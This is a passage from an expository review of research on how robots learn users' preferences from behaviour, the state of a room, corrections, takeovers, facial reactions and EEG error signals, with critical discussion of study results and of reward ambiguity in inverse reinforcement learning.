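Candon and colleagues first tested PIE in 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, then with 21 people who made three pizzas each. Error in the table is the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. To get the conflict rate, the researchers simulated a robot that acted on the learned weights and counted how many of its actions differed from the best ones under the person's true preferences.

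| Measure | Explicit only | Implicit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, simulation | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Error, 21 people | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Conflicting robot actions, 21 people | 47% | 33% | 36% |

In the simulation, combining explicit and implicit feedback worked significantly better than using either alone. The near-tie between the two is less informative because the averages cover three settings of β. In one setting, the robot treated button presses as almost random, although the simulated users pressed the correct button at every step, and the error from explicit feedback rose to 0.44. The published averages imply that the error was roughly 0.15 in the other two settings, compared with a little over 0.2 for implicit feedback. So the robot learned more from perfect feedback on every action than from watching, but real cooks don't give such feedback.

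The real cooks worked with a robot arm, while a small tabletop robot occasionally reminded them to use the buttons. Each person first made a practice pizza so the researchers could estimate that person's β for each kind of feedback. Participants then chose a preference from a set and went through hypothetical situations to make sure they understood it.

Combining the two kinds of feedback again gave the lowest error, but the overall difference between the three conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Implicit feedback alone gave the lowest conflict rate, but its lead over the combination was small compared with the uncertainty in both figures, so the study doesn't show that adding button presses does harm. It also doesn't show that the robot had learned enough, since about a third of its actions would still have gone against the person's preferences. The researchers ran the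 learning afterwards on recorded data, so nobody experienced these conflicts directly.

These results do not show that observing people works better than asking them, because the explicit feedback came from volunteered button presses, not from answers to preference queries. If the robot had chosen informative pairs of behaviours to ask about, it might have learned much more from the same number of responses. The participants had also just picked a preference and discussed it, so their actions probably reflected it more closely than usual.

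Another reason for caution is that the person and the robot share the same weights. This suits two partners assembling a pizza together, but not someone who wants a car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

### Evidence left in the surroundings

A robot can also learn from the effects of actions it never saw. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who sends a robot to a door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. Alice has been walking around the room, yet the vase is intact. Most ways of crossing the room without regard for the vase would have broken it, so she probably cares about it.

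Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), extends the Boltzmann model from one observed action to a whole history that nobody recorded:

P(state | w) = sum of P(history | w) over every history that ends in that state

RLSP looks for the weights that make the observed state most probable. The robot then adds this inferred reward to the reward for its instructions, and a setting controls the balance between them.

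Some invented numbers show how the evidence builds up. Suppose that each time Alice crosses the room, the vase survives with probability 0.95 if she cares about it and 0.5 if she doesn't. An intact vase then multiplies the odds that she cares by 1.9 after one crossing and by about 25 after five.

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in grid worlds small enough for a computer to consider every possible history. In one, the robot had no instructions but found two apples in a basket near some apple trees. It inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more. In another, a toy train was still running and one of two batteries was missing. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, and gave it the remaining battery when needed.

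A simpler way to protect a vase is to penalise the robot for changing anything, but such penalties apply to wanted and unwanted changes alike. Both penalty methods tested discouraged the robot from using the battery, and neither led it to keep the train running unless it was instructed to. One method made the robot break a moving train so that the train's position would stay the same.

RLSP failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken. The vase would have stayed intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about her preference and broke the vase on the way to its own goal. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because in some of the histories it considered, she would have walked past it.

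The robot also has to guess how long Alice has been acting. Two apples in a basket suggest a strong interest in collecting apples if she has worked for only a few minutes, but very little if she has worked all day. When the robot assumed too long a period, it still learned what to avoid but was worse at inferring which tasks she wanted done.

RLSP needs hand-written features and a complete model of how the world works, and it is only practical when there are few enough possible histories to sum over. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed some of these requirements by training neural networks to simulate backwards from the observed state. The method compares these simulated pasts with what a person would do under the current reward estimate, and adjusts the estimate until the two match. It still needs a simulator, but it can learn the features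 itself.

They tested the method on simulated bodies, and the results varied by task. Given a single snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" running backwards, their method scored 5,730. A much simpler method, which just rewarded states that resembled the snapshot, scored 12,443, close to the 13,361 of a policy trained on the true reward. But the simpler method failed to reproduce a less obvious skill, moving forward while balanced on one leg, which their method learned fairly well from one snapshot. These experiments tested physical skills, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would infer one person's taste in a real kitchen.

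The state of a room also can't show what its owner wanted to do but never did. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so a robot would be wrong to infer that he prefers the mess. They add that several people usually shape the same space, while the method assumes that only one person did.

### How people arrange their homes

Storage is a more practical use of the same idea, because people put things away according to preferences they seldom explain. A robot unpacking the shopping can infer these preferences from what is already on the shelves and how the user arranged things before.

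For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) collected arrangements from 72 online workers. Each worker organised six sets of objects in one virtual setting, such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. The researchers then removed objects from one arrangement and tested whether a model could put them back where the worker had placed them, given the worker's other five arrangements and the objects left in place.

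Their model, ContextSortLM, uses a language model in three steps. It first writes rules for each earlier arrangement. It then merges the rules into one structured description, which can list several acceptable places for the same kind of object. Finally, it places the new objects by completing a short program that already contains the current contents of the shelves. The merging step matters because someone may keep peanut butter on two shelves, and simply joining the rules from two days would produce a contradiction.

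ContextSortLM put 59% of objects where the user had. The figure was 53% for a variant of another language-model system that also used both the earlier arrangements and the current shelves, and 28% for NeatNet, an older neural network with little training data for each setting. The experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model might well do better.

An exact match is a strict standard, since a user may be equally happy with either of two shelves. Ramachandruni and Chernova therefore had 108 people judge the results of four models. Participants rated ContextSortLM's arrangement a perfect match for the user's preferences in 38% to 61% of judgements, depending on the type of furniture. They tolerated most variations but objected to irrelevant items in places with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer. For furniture with a grid of identical shelves, they found no model's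 arrangement a perfect match in 27% of judgements. Some said they couldn't tell what the user's preferences were, even after studying the earlier arrangements.

One odd placement can also mislead the model. If a mug once ended up in the fridge, ContextSortLM may treat the fridge as an acceptable place for mugs. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) presents a more cautious system. A small model learns where the user puts things and queries a language model when it is uncertain, and the system can also decline to place an object.

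The familiar weights and features can also describe arrangements, provided that the features capture people's reasons. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) proposes four features: whether an item fits the space, whether frequently used items are easy to reach, whether related items are together, and whether an item is where most people would expect it. A planner given preferences derived from participants produced arrangements close to the participants' own. Such a description is easier to carry over to a new kitchen than a list of shelves, because "things I use every day should be within reach" still applies there.

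### What people try out

People also reveal their interests when they explore what a robot can do. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) uses this exploration to learn which features of robot behaviour matter to people. Most of the methods so far start with a given list of these features.

In one study, 25 people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that finds lost items. One signal had to show that the robot was searching, and another that it had found the item. Each signal combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement, chosen from thousands of options. Participants could browse up to 100 options at a time and try any of them on the robot, or they could answer queries by picking a favourite from three.

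The learning method, called CLEA, separates the options a person tried from the ones they ignored. It trains a network to describe each option with a list of numbers. The training repeatedly takes two options from one group and one from the other, then makes the descriptions of the first two more alike and moves the third's further away. Over many people's searches, options that attract similar interest end up with similar descriptions.

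| | Trying options out | Answering queries |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per person | 73 | 15 |
| Average time for each | 9 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Average total time | 10.9 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

Each trial took a third as long as a query, but participants spent more total time exploring than answering queries. The exploration counts as evidence that required no extra effort only because participants were trying to find a good signal for their own purposes and nobody asked them to label anything.

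The researchers then had 42 new people rank signals, and tested how quickly a weighted sum of the learned features could recover each person's favourite. They compared features for videos, sounds and head movements at five levels of detail. Features from CLEA, alone or combined with another training method, came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons. CLEA alone came first only once, and the best combination varied.

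CLEA gives the robot a better list of features, so that later users can teach it their preferences with fewer rankings or comparisons, but it doesn't learn what any one user wants. It may also stop getting new evidence, because people who already know a robot and have settled on its behaviour have little reason to keep exploring.

### Can current models find the preference?

A general-purpose model might be able to work out the relevant preference by watching a user, without a hand-written feature list. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the Preference-based Planning benchmark to test this in *Inferring the Unspoken*. The 2026 version of the paper covers 290 preferences in simulated homes and other buildings. Seventy-five concern details of an action, such as how full to fill a cup; 135 concern choices between options, such as where to store eggs; and 80 concern the order of tasks.

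In each test, the model receives three unlabelled demonstrations of a user's behaviour, followed by a vague instruction such as "prepare an apple" in a new room. The demonstrations show several habits, so the model has to work out which is relevant. It then writes a plan, and the researchers count the steps they would have to add, delete or replace to match the correct plan.

The main experiments covered preferences about options and order, and compared three conditions. The model either planned directly from the demonstrations, stated the user's preference in words before planning, or received the true preference from the researchers. Gemini-3.1-Pro worked from video frames, and GPT-5.5 worked from written logs of the actions and scenes. The correct plans averaged about 16 steps for options and 36 for order.

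| Preference and model | Errors when planning directly | Errors when stating the preference first | Errors when given the true preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8.7 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Options, GPT-5.5 | 6.1 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Order, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 24.5 | 12.6 | 10.2 |
| Order, GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 12.5 | 9.8 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models fail mainly at acquiring the preference rather than at planning with it. The evidence is very clear for options, where nearly all the errors disappear when the model knows the preference. For order, knowing the preference removes a little over half of the errors. About ten remain, so long plans are still a separate problem.

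Stating the preference first roughly halved the errors in all four rows. After seeing a user wash fruit before cutting it, Gemini-3.1-Pro often left out the brief washing step when it planned without first stating the preference. Putting the habit into words made the model more likely to include that step. A written preference is also useful in a home robot because the user can read and correct it.

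The researchers also checked how often the models named the right preference, with and without the demonstrations:

| Preference and model | With three demonstrations | With none |
|---|---|---|
| Options, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 63% | 32% |
| Options, GPT-5.5 | 92% | 82% |
| Order, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 52% | 14% |
| Order, GPT-5.5 | 78% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 named 82% of the option preferences without seeing the user do anything. This suggests that many of these preferences are what most people would want, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can learn an unusual preference. The order preferences are a better test of learning from behaviour because common sense helps little with them. Three demonstrations raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on order preferences from 19% to 78%.

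Xu and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two models to the difficulty of extracting a preference from video. That is plausible, but they gave GPT-5.5 only the logs and Gemini-3.1-Pro only the video, so some of the gap may come from the models themselves. Testing in a different room from the demonstrations also reduced accuracy on order more for Gemini-3.1-Pro (from 68% to 52%) than for GPT-5.5 (from 87% to 78%).

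Even the logs make the problem easier than it would be in a real home. The people in the demonstrations are simulated, and the researchers defined their preferences in advance. The benchmark also gives the model three relevant episodes, whereas a household robot would have to find such episodes among months of recordings.

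## Inferring preferences from corrections, takeovers and involuntary reactions

A car that copies its owner's driving may be too bold for that owner as a passenger, who may then wince or grab the wheel. Such reactions are evidence of what the person thinks of the robot's own behaviour, so the robot can learn from them without assuming that people want it to act as they do. Some reactions are deliberate, such as pushing the robot's arm or taking over the controls, while others, such as a frown or a change in brain activity, can be involuntary.

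### How a push changes the robot's estimate

A robot can treat a push on its arm as a choice of the trajectory bent to fit it. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard formula for how probable that choice is under a given set of weights w:

P(bent trajectory | w) ∝ exp(w · ΔΦ − λ × (size of the change)²)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and ΔΦ lists how much the push changed each feature. The first term is the improvement in reward. The second reflects people's reluctance to push hard: a big change has to bring a big improvement to be worth the effort. The number λ sets how reluctant they are. The robot then updates its weights with a simple rule:

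new weights = old weights + α × ΔΦ

Features that the push increased gain weight, and features that it reduced lose weight. The number α sets the size of the step.

Suppose the robot carries the mug along the direct route and the user pushes the arm away from the laptop. The push raises the average clearance from 10 cm to 30 cm, or 2 units of 10 cm, but also tips the mug by 1 unit of tilt. With α = 0.5, the weight on clearance rises by 1 and the weight on tilt by 0.5. The robot learns to keep clear of the laptop, but it also infers that the user prefers the mug tilted.

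Some evidence supports the idea that people trade effort against precision. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people stood beside a robot arm while it put coloured shapes into matching holes, and corrected it by hand whenever they saw fit. Corrections that took more force tended to be more precise, although the relationship was weak.

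*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* presents a method that needs no feature list. It takes the part of the motion that the person corrected, generates many slightly deformed copies, and trains a neural network to score the person's version above the copies. The tilted mug is still a problem, because the network learns to prefer the tilted path to similar paths with the mug upright.

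### Using a remark to explain the push

People often say something as they push, and even a short remark can show which feature they had in mind. QuickLAP gives a language model the remark, a description of the scene, the robot's current weights and the feature changes that the push caused. The model reports which features the remark concerns, how much their weights should change and how confident it is. For each of those features, the robot combines the two sources:

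change in weight = g × (change suggested by the push) + (1 − g) × (change suggested by the remark)

The less confident the language model is, the closer g is to 1 and the more the robot relies on the push. For all other features, the robot shrinks the change suggested by the push almost to zero.

In the mug example, the user might say "keep away from the laptop" while pushing. Based on the push alone, the clearance weight would rise by 1. If the language model's output is an increase of 2 and g is 0.5, the weight rises by 1.5, while the weight on tilt barely changes. A vague remark such as "careful!" would leave g close to 1, and the model might link the remark to both features.

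Abi Nader and colleagues tested this with 15 non-experts, who used a steering wheel to correct a simulated car and spoke as they did so. Each participant tried three versions of the system:

| Measure | Steering alone | Remarks alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the learned behaviour | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Understandability | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Ease of use | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Average rank (3 is best) | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

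The combination had significantly lower error than either signal alone, and participants ranked it significantly higher. They didn't find it significantly easier to use, which is unsurprising since they had to steer and talk at the same time.

Real remarks were much less helpful than simulated ones. In a simulated arm task, remarks alone worked about as well as remarks and pushes together, with errors of 0.043 and 0.044, compared with 0.102 for pushes alone. But the simulated users named the relevant feature fairly directly. Real people said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any feature, and one told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. The remarks-only version also didn't test speech by itself, because the language model was also given what the steering had changed.

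The study also provides limited evidence about personal preferences because participants were first shown the behaviour they had to teach, and so passed on a preference the researchers had chosen. They corrected a car with a wheel rather than pushing a robot arm. The 12 experts in a pilot study did use a real arm, but they moved it with a 3D mouse. Each correction took roughly 3 to 6 seconds to process, which is tolerable for a robot handling a mug but slow for a car. Abi Nader and colleagues expect faster models to cut this to under a second.

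### Takeovers, and the decision not to take over

In a takeover, the person steers the robot for a while and then hands control back. *PreferenceFlow* learns from takeovers, but a robot spends most of its time acting without interruption. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue that this uninterrupted time is informative too, because a person who watches and does nothing has probably judged the robot's actions good enough.

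In the model, a person decides whether to take over based on how good their own action would be, how good they expect the robot's action to be, and how much effort taking over requires.

P(takeover) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

The value of an action is the total reward it leads to, and c is the effort. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, so −1 becomes 16%, 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. The model uses the person's expectation because people have to decide before they see what the robot does next. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because a collision would do more harm.

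Suppose the robot sets off along the direct route past the laptop. A user who wants it to keep clear of the laptop could gain 2 units of reward by taking over. A user who wants it to be quick would choose the same route as the robot, so taking over would gain them nothing.

| Effort c | Chance of a takeover, "keep clear" | Chance of a takeover, "be quick" | What a takeover does to the odds | What no takeover does to the odds |
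|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 5.3 times higher for "keep clear" | 5.3 times higher for "be quick" |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% | About 120 times higher for "keep clear" | 1.2 times higher for "be quick" |

Inaction is as informative as a takeover when taking over is easy. When it is hard, a takeover is nearly conclusive evidence that the user dislikes the route, but inaction means very little, because even a user who dislikes the route usually won't get up to intervene. A robot that underestimates the effort will therefore mistake reluctance to intervene for approval. In MILE, the designer sets the effort term c by hand for each task instead of measuring it.

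MILE also learns without estimating feature weights. It trains one neural network to choose the robot's actions and another to predict what the person expects the robot to do, and adjusts both until the recorded takeovers and non-takeovers become probable. In a test where a real arm had to fit an octagonal block through a hole, the robot couldn't do the task at first but reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each. Robots trained with other methods for learning from takeovers struggled to improve.

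Korkmaz and Bıyık then had ten people supervise the same arm, which they controlled around 30% to 40% of the time. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting that nobody would take over. Most participants rated the speed of learning as adequate. Participants had watched three of the robot's attempts beforehand, so they had some idea what to expect. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes accurate expectations, which a new owner may not have.

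### How much does inaction mean?

The study by Wang and colleagues can be used to check the assumption that inaction means approval, because the robot arm followed a script and the researchers knew which attempts would have failed without help. The arm would have succeeded on its own in 25% of attempts for half of the participants and in 75% for the other half.

| Measure | Arm that succeeds 25% of the time | Arm that succeeds 75% of the time |
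|---|---|---|
| Failures that people left uncorrected | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of uncorrected attempts that were failures (calculated from the rows above) | 26% | 1% |

People scrutinised the better arm more closely, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and miss its mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants held the better arm to a higher standard and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt.

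They also advise that a highly competent robot treat inaction as weaker approval, because 7.1% of the better arm's uncorrected attempts reportedly failed, compared with 4.1% of the worse arm's. But those figures don't fit the other rates in the study, which imply the 1% and 26% in the table. If the other rates are right, the advice should be reversed, because inaction is stronger evidence of success when the robot is competent than when it isn't.

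Everyone in this study knew which hole was correct. Inaction is probably weaker evidence of preferences, because people may not think it worth pushing a robot that passes closer to the laptop than they would like.

### Applying one takeover to several moments

Takeovers take human effort, so researchers try to learn more from each one. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) assign a value of 1 to the person's actions and −1 to the robot actions that the person interrupted. Uninterrupted actions get no label. The robot estimates their value from the situations they lead to, so an action also gains value if it leads towards well-rated behaviour. With this method, two real robots, one four-legged and one wheeled, learned to avoid obstacles or follow a person after no more than 15 minutes of training.

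Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, extend a takeover into a future that never happened:

1. The robot predicts where it would go over the next ten steps, about one second, if it kept repeating its current action. It shows this path on the screen.
2. If the path looks bad, the person takes over. For example, they might steer left when the car is about to hit a traffic cone.
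3. The robot records that the person prefers "steer left" to its own action in the current situation.
4. It records the same preference for the next few situations on its predicted path, although the person prevented them from happening.
5. It trains on all of these pairs, and also learns to imitate the person's actions directly.

For each pair, the training makes the preferred action more probable than the rejected one:

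P(person's action preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (log π(person's action) − log π(robot's action))))

Here π is the probability the robot assigns to each action. The formula is the Boltzmann choice model for two options, with log π in place of the reward, so the robot learns what to do without a separate reward function.

In step 4, the robot has to guess how far to extend the preference. Steering left is correct when the cone is ahead, but it may be wrong three time steps later. If the robot extends the preference to too few situations, it doesn't learn about the dangerous ones, and if it extends it to too many, it learns corrections that nobody would make. In the driving simulator, extending it over four predicted time steps worked best.

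With a human supervisor, the method reached a 76% success rate on new roads after 10,000 steps, of which the person controlled 2,900. The best of the other methods reached 46%, with 4,900 steps under human control. When a trained network supervised instead, removing the preference pairs and keeping only the imitation reduced success from 81% to 42%. All of these experiments were in simulation, and Cai and colleagues assume that the supervisor always knows the best correction.

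### When people take over, and how well they do it

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied how real people take over and found evidence against that assumption. The researchers recorded eight people who already knew how to control robots remotely as they supervised a simulated arm learning three tasks, such as picking up a can. They also trained a near-perfect robot for each task and used it to estimate how promising every situation and action was.

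People mostly took over after progress had stalled. The robot's action at the moment of a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times, but over the preceding steps its situation had usually stopped improving or had got worse. A rule based on recent progress caught 61% of takeovers in new data, compared with 45% for a rule based on the quality of the current action. Both rules produced mostly false alarms. Real takeovers made up only 17.5% of the moments flagged by the progress rule and 11.4% of those flagged by the action rule.

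This is a problem for models such as MILE, which use only the current situation, a limitation Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge. If people wait to see whether the robot recovers, the action they interrupt may not be the one that bothered them, and their inaction in the seconds before isn't approval. But the study's setup may have contributed to the finding. Participants were there to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so stalls were an obvious cue.

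The corrections were unreliable. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, and about 30% of takeovers left the robot further from finishing the task. If a robot treated each correction as a choice of the better of two actions, and that choice was right 60% of the time, each correction would provide about 0.03 bits of information, compared with 0.47 for the original mug question.

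These figures may understate how well people did. Participants watched two camera views and used a 3D mouse that couldn't rotate the gripper. Some also had a different plan from the robot's. Someone who wants to grasp the can from the left may have to undo part of an approach from the right, which the score counts as lost progress. The tasks also rewarded only success, so a correction that made the motion slower but closer to what the person preferred would have counted as a mistake.

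Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat corrections as hints about what to try. Their method gives the robot a small bonus for actions taken during a takeover, but keeps the bonus from spreading to the moments before the takeover. Otherwise the robot could learn to value getting stuck because it leads to a takeover. On three tasks with a real arm and one supervisor, success rates were 10 to 50% higher than with other methods, and the supervisor's effort was almost 30% lower.

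This solution can fail to preserve a user's preferences, because the bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer and the robot goes back to optimising the task alone. That is sensible if people intervene only because the robot is failing. But if a user takes over because they want the mug kept further from the laptop, the robot may return to the shorter route once the takeovers stop.

### Facial reactions and gaze

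People can react to a robot without touching anything. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that people scowl at robot vacuum cleaners whether or not the machines can learn from it. They argue that using these reactions takes no extra effort from the person.

Reactions are hard to interpret. A smile can express satisfaction, amusement or frustration. A reaction can come after the event or in anticipation of it, and some expressions last less than half a second. The person may also be reacting to something else in the room.

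Cui and colleagues trained a system on people's reactions to events with known rewards. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the score, so they had a reason to care. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research. Software measured facial movements and head position in video of the participants, and a neural network learned to convert a few seconds of these measurements into probabilities for the possible rewards. The network's input didn't include the game, so the researchers could also apply it to other tasks.

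To find out how much information the faces contained, the six researchers tried the task themselves. They watched the recordings alongside a disguised version of the game and ranked the three kinds of event from best to worst. They averaged 0.21 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. Only one of them, who scored 0.57, did significantly better than chance. That result suggests that the faces do contain the information, but most of the six couldn't extract it, even with just three kinds of event to rank.

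The network had some success at ranking events from recorded reactions, improving the taxi's behaviour using live ones, and evaluating a robot arm that sorted cans for recycling. But the study provides limited evidence about preferences. Everyone wanted the same thing because the researchers paid them to. Participants also sat in an isolated room with nothing to do but watch, whereas someone cooking dinner might not look at the robot at all.

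*REACT* (2024) provides two datasets that combine people's natural reactions to robots with their deliberate evaluations over time. It reports preliminary evidence that the history of the interaction matters for interpreting a reaction. For example, a blank face may mean something different after the robot's first mistake than after its tenth.

Gaze could help a robot tell what a person is frowning at. The system by Cui and colleagues couldn't do this because it measured head position but not eye direction. If the user frowns while looking at the gap between the mug and the laptop, clearance is a more likely cause than speed. But gaze mainly shows attention. A user may stare at the laptop because the mug is too close or because a message has arrived, so a robot would still need another signal to tell whether they were displeased.

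### Error-related potentials

Brain activity is the least deliberate of these signals. An error-related potential is a brief, characteristic change in the brain's electrical activity that occurs when a person notices an error, including one made by a robot. Electroencephalography (EEG) can detect it through electrodes on the scalp. People produce the signal automatically, so in principle they can evaluate a robot without pressing a button or changing their expression.

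Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, turn the signal into a reward in three steps:

1. A neural network, the decoder, receives a two-second piece of the EEG recording and estimates the probability p that the person has just noticed an error.
2. The system calculates a reward of 1 − p. If the decoder is 90% sure that there was an error, the robot gets 0.1.
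3. It combines this with the ordinary rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions, and trains the robot on the result.

The recordings came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot do unexpected things. The researchers tested the decoder on each person after training it on the other 11, so that a new user wouldn't have to calibrate it. It classified most people's signals correctly 70% to 90% of the time, but for a few it did little better than chance.

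A simulated arm then had to carry a can past several obstacles. Late in training, it succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain signal, 54% with a detailed hand-designed reward, and none with only the ordinary rewards. The results varied widely between training runs.

In a follow-up with a similar task, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, changed the reward to 0.5 − p, so that a likely error became a penalty and an uncertain signal counted for almost nothing. They also varied the weight of the brain signal:

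| Weight of the brain signal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

A moderate weight helped, but a weight of 0.5 made the robot so cautious that it did worse than with no brain signal. In the earlier study, the highest weight tested (0.7) gave the best results. The weights aren't directly comparable because the two reward formulas differ, but a designer would apparently have to tune the weight for each system.

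Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), describes the same experiment as the paper by Kim, Shin and Lee, with an identical table of results. The follow-up is a separate experiment but uses the same public dataset, so all three publications rest on the brain activity of the same 12 people and are not fully independent evidence.

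None of those people saw the simulated arm. The researchers replayed old recordings during training, so any connection between a brain signal and a particular movement came from the design of the simulation. The experiments show that a robot can learn from feedback with this many mistakes, but they don't show that a person's brain would produce an error signal for something much subtler than a robot doing something unexpected, such as a robot carrying a mug a little too close to a laptop.

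When errors are rare, a decoder's accuracy also overstates how reliable its error flags are. Suppose one robot action in ten is a mistake, and the decoder is right 80% of the time for mistakes and correct actions alike. In 100 actions, it flags 8 of the 10 mistakes but also 18 of the 90 correct actions, so fewer than a third of its flags are right. Even a correct flag, like a thumbs-down, doesn't show whether the problem was the clearance, the speed or the tilt of the mug.

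### The burden of supervising and of wearing sensors

People have to be in a position to give these signals, which adds to the burden of giving them. Researchers often present the signals as a way to avoid the burden of questions. Kim, Shin and Lee, for example, say that button presses and comparisons interrupt people and impose a heavy mental load.

| Signal | What people had to do |
|---|---|
| Pushes on an arm (Wang and colleagues) | Stand beside the arm for 64 attempts and correct about half of them |
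| Takeovers of an arm (Korkmaz and Bıyık) | Hold a controller and steer around 30% to 40% of the time |
| Takeovers of a simulated car (Cai and colleagues) | Check a new predicted path every second and drive 29% of the time |
| Takeovers of mobile robots (Peng and colleagues) | Follow the robot for up to 15 minutes, ready to intervene at any moment |
| Facial reactions (Cui and colleagues) | Sit in front of a camera and watch |
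| Brain signals (Kim and colleagues) | Wear 32 electrodes and watch |

Cai and colleagues write that older takeover methods place a significant cognitive burden on people, who must constantly monitor the robot and predict what it will do. They show the robot's predicted path on the screen to reduce this burden. In their main results, however, they count the steps the person controlled, and someone who never touches the controls may still have been concentrating the whole time.

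Supervising a robot can therefore take more time and effort than answering questions. In 15 minutes, a person could answer about 20 comparisons at the pace in the study by Shankar and colleagues (44 seconds each). Answers to 20 well-chosen questions can reveal a good deal about the weights of a few known features, and the person could give them sitting down at a convenient time. Comparing the two isn't entirely fair, since the supervisors in most of these studies were teaching a robot to do a task at all, which takes far more evidence than teaching it a preference about how to do the task.

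The objection also depends on whether the person would be watching anyway. A passenger in a self-driving car and a worker who shares a bench with a robot arm are already there. For them, an occasional push or takeover takes little effort and also fixes the immediate problem, which answering a question doesn't do. A method that requires watching the robot doesn't help someone who bought it so they could leave the kitchen.

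Sensors have drawbacks too. A camera pointed at the user's face takes no effort, but the user has to accept being filmed at home. An electrode cap is hard to justify for someone who could say "further from the laptop". It makes more sense for people who can't easily push a robot's arm, hold a controller or speak, because every other way of giving feedback is hard for them too. Kim, Shin and Lee mention assistive technology as a possible use, but the decoder would need to be reliable for the particular user, and its accuracy was close to chance for a few of the 12 people in the dataset.

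## When behaviour misleads a robot about preferences

Better sensors would let a robot observe more of what its user does, but not why. A user may carry a mug the long way round a laptop to protect the laptop, out of habit, because a chair is in the way, or because they wrongly believe the other route is slower. Economists and computer scientists have studied for decades how far preferences can be inferred from behaviour. Some of their results are discouraging, but most of the problems have at least a partial solution.

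### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. A basic problem, which Ng and Russell (2000) identified in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives, which settles on a reward but adds no evidence about the person's preferences.

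The Boltzmann model rules out the zero reward for anyone who clearly favours one route, because a person who cared about nothing would choose at random. A subtler ambiguity remains. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a whole family of rewards that produce identical behaviour:

new reward(s, a) = old reward(s, a) + γ × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

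Here s is the current state, a is the action, γ is the weight on the future, and h can be any function of the state. Take γ = 1, and let h be 5 in the hallway and 0 everywhere else. Turning left at the kitchen door into the hallway now earns 5 extra points, and leaving the hallway loses 5. These changes cancel out on every trip to the desk, so the user behaves the same way under both rewards. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this ambiguity remains however rich the data is.

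Learning the second reward does no harm until the robot's surroundings or body change. If the user moves to a home where turning left at the kitchen door leads straight into the living room, the robot still gets 5 points for turning left but no longer loses them later, so it turns left for no good reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that performs well in the city where it learned and fails on rural roads. They also describe a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs. A method that had mixed the reward with the way the body used to move failed completely, while one designed to separate them let the robot develop a crawling gait.

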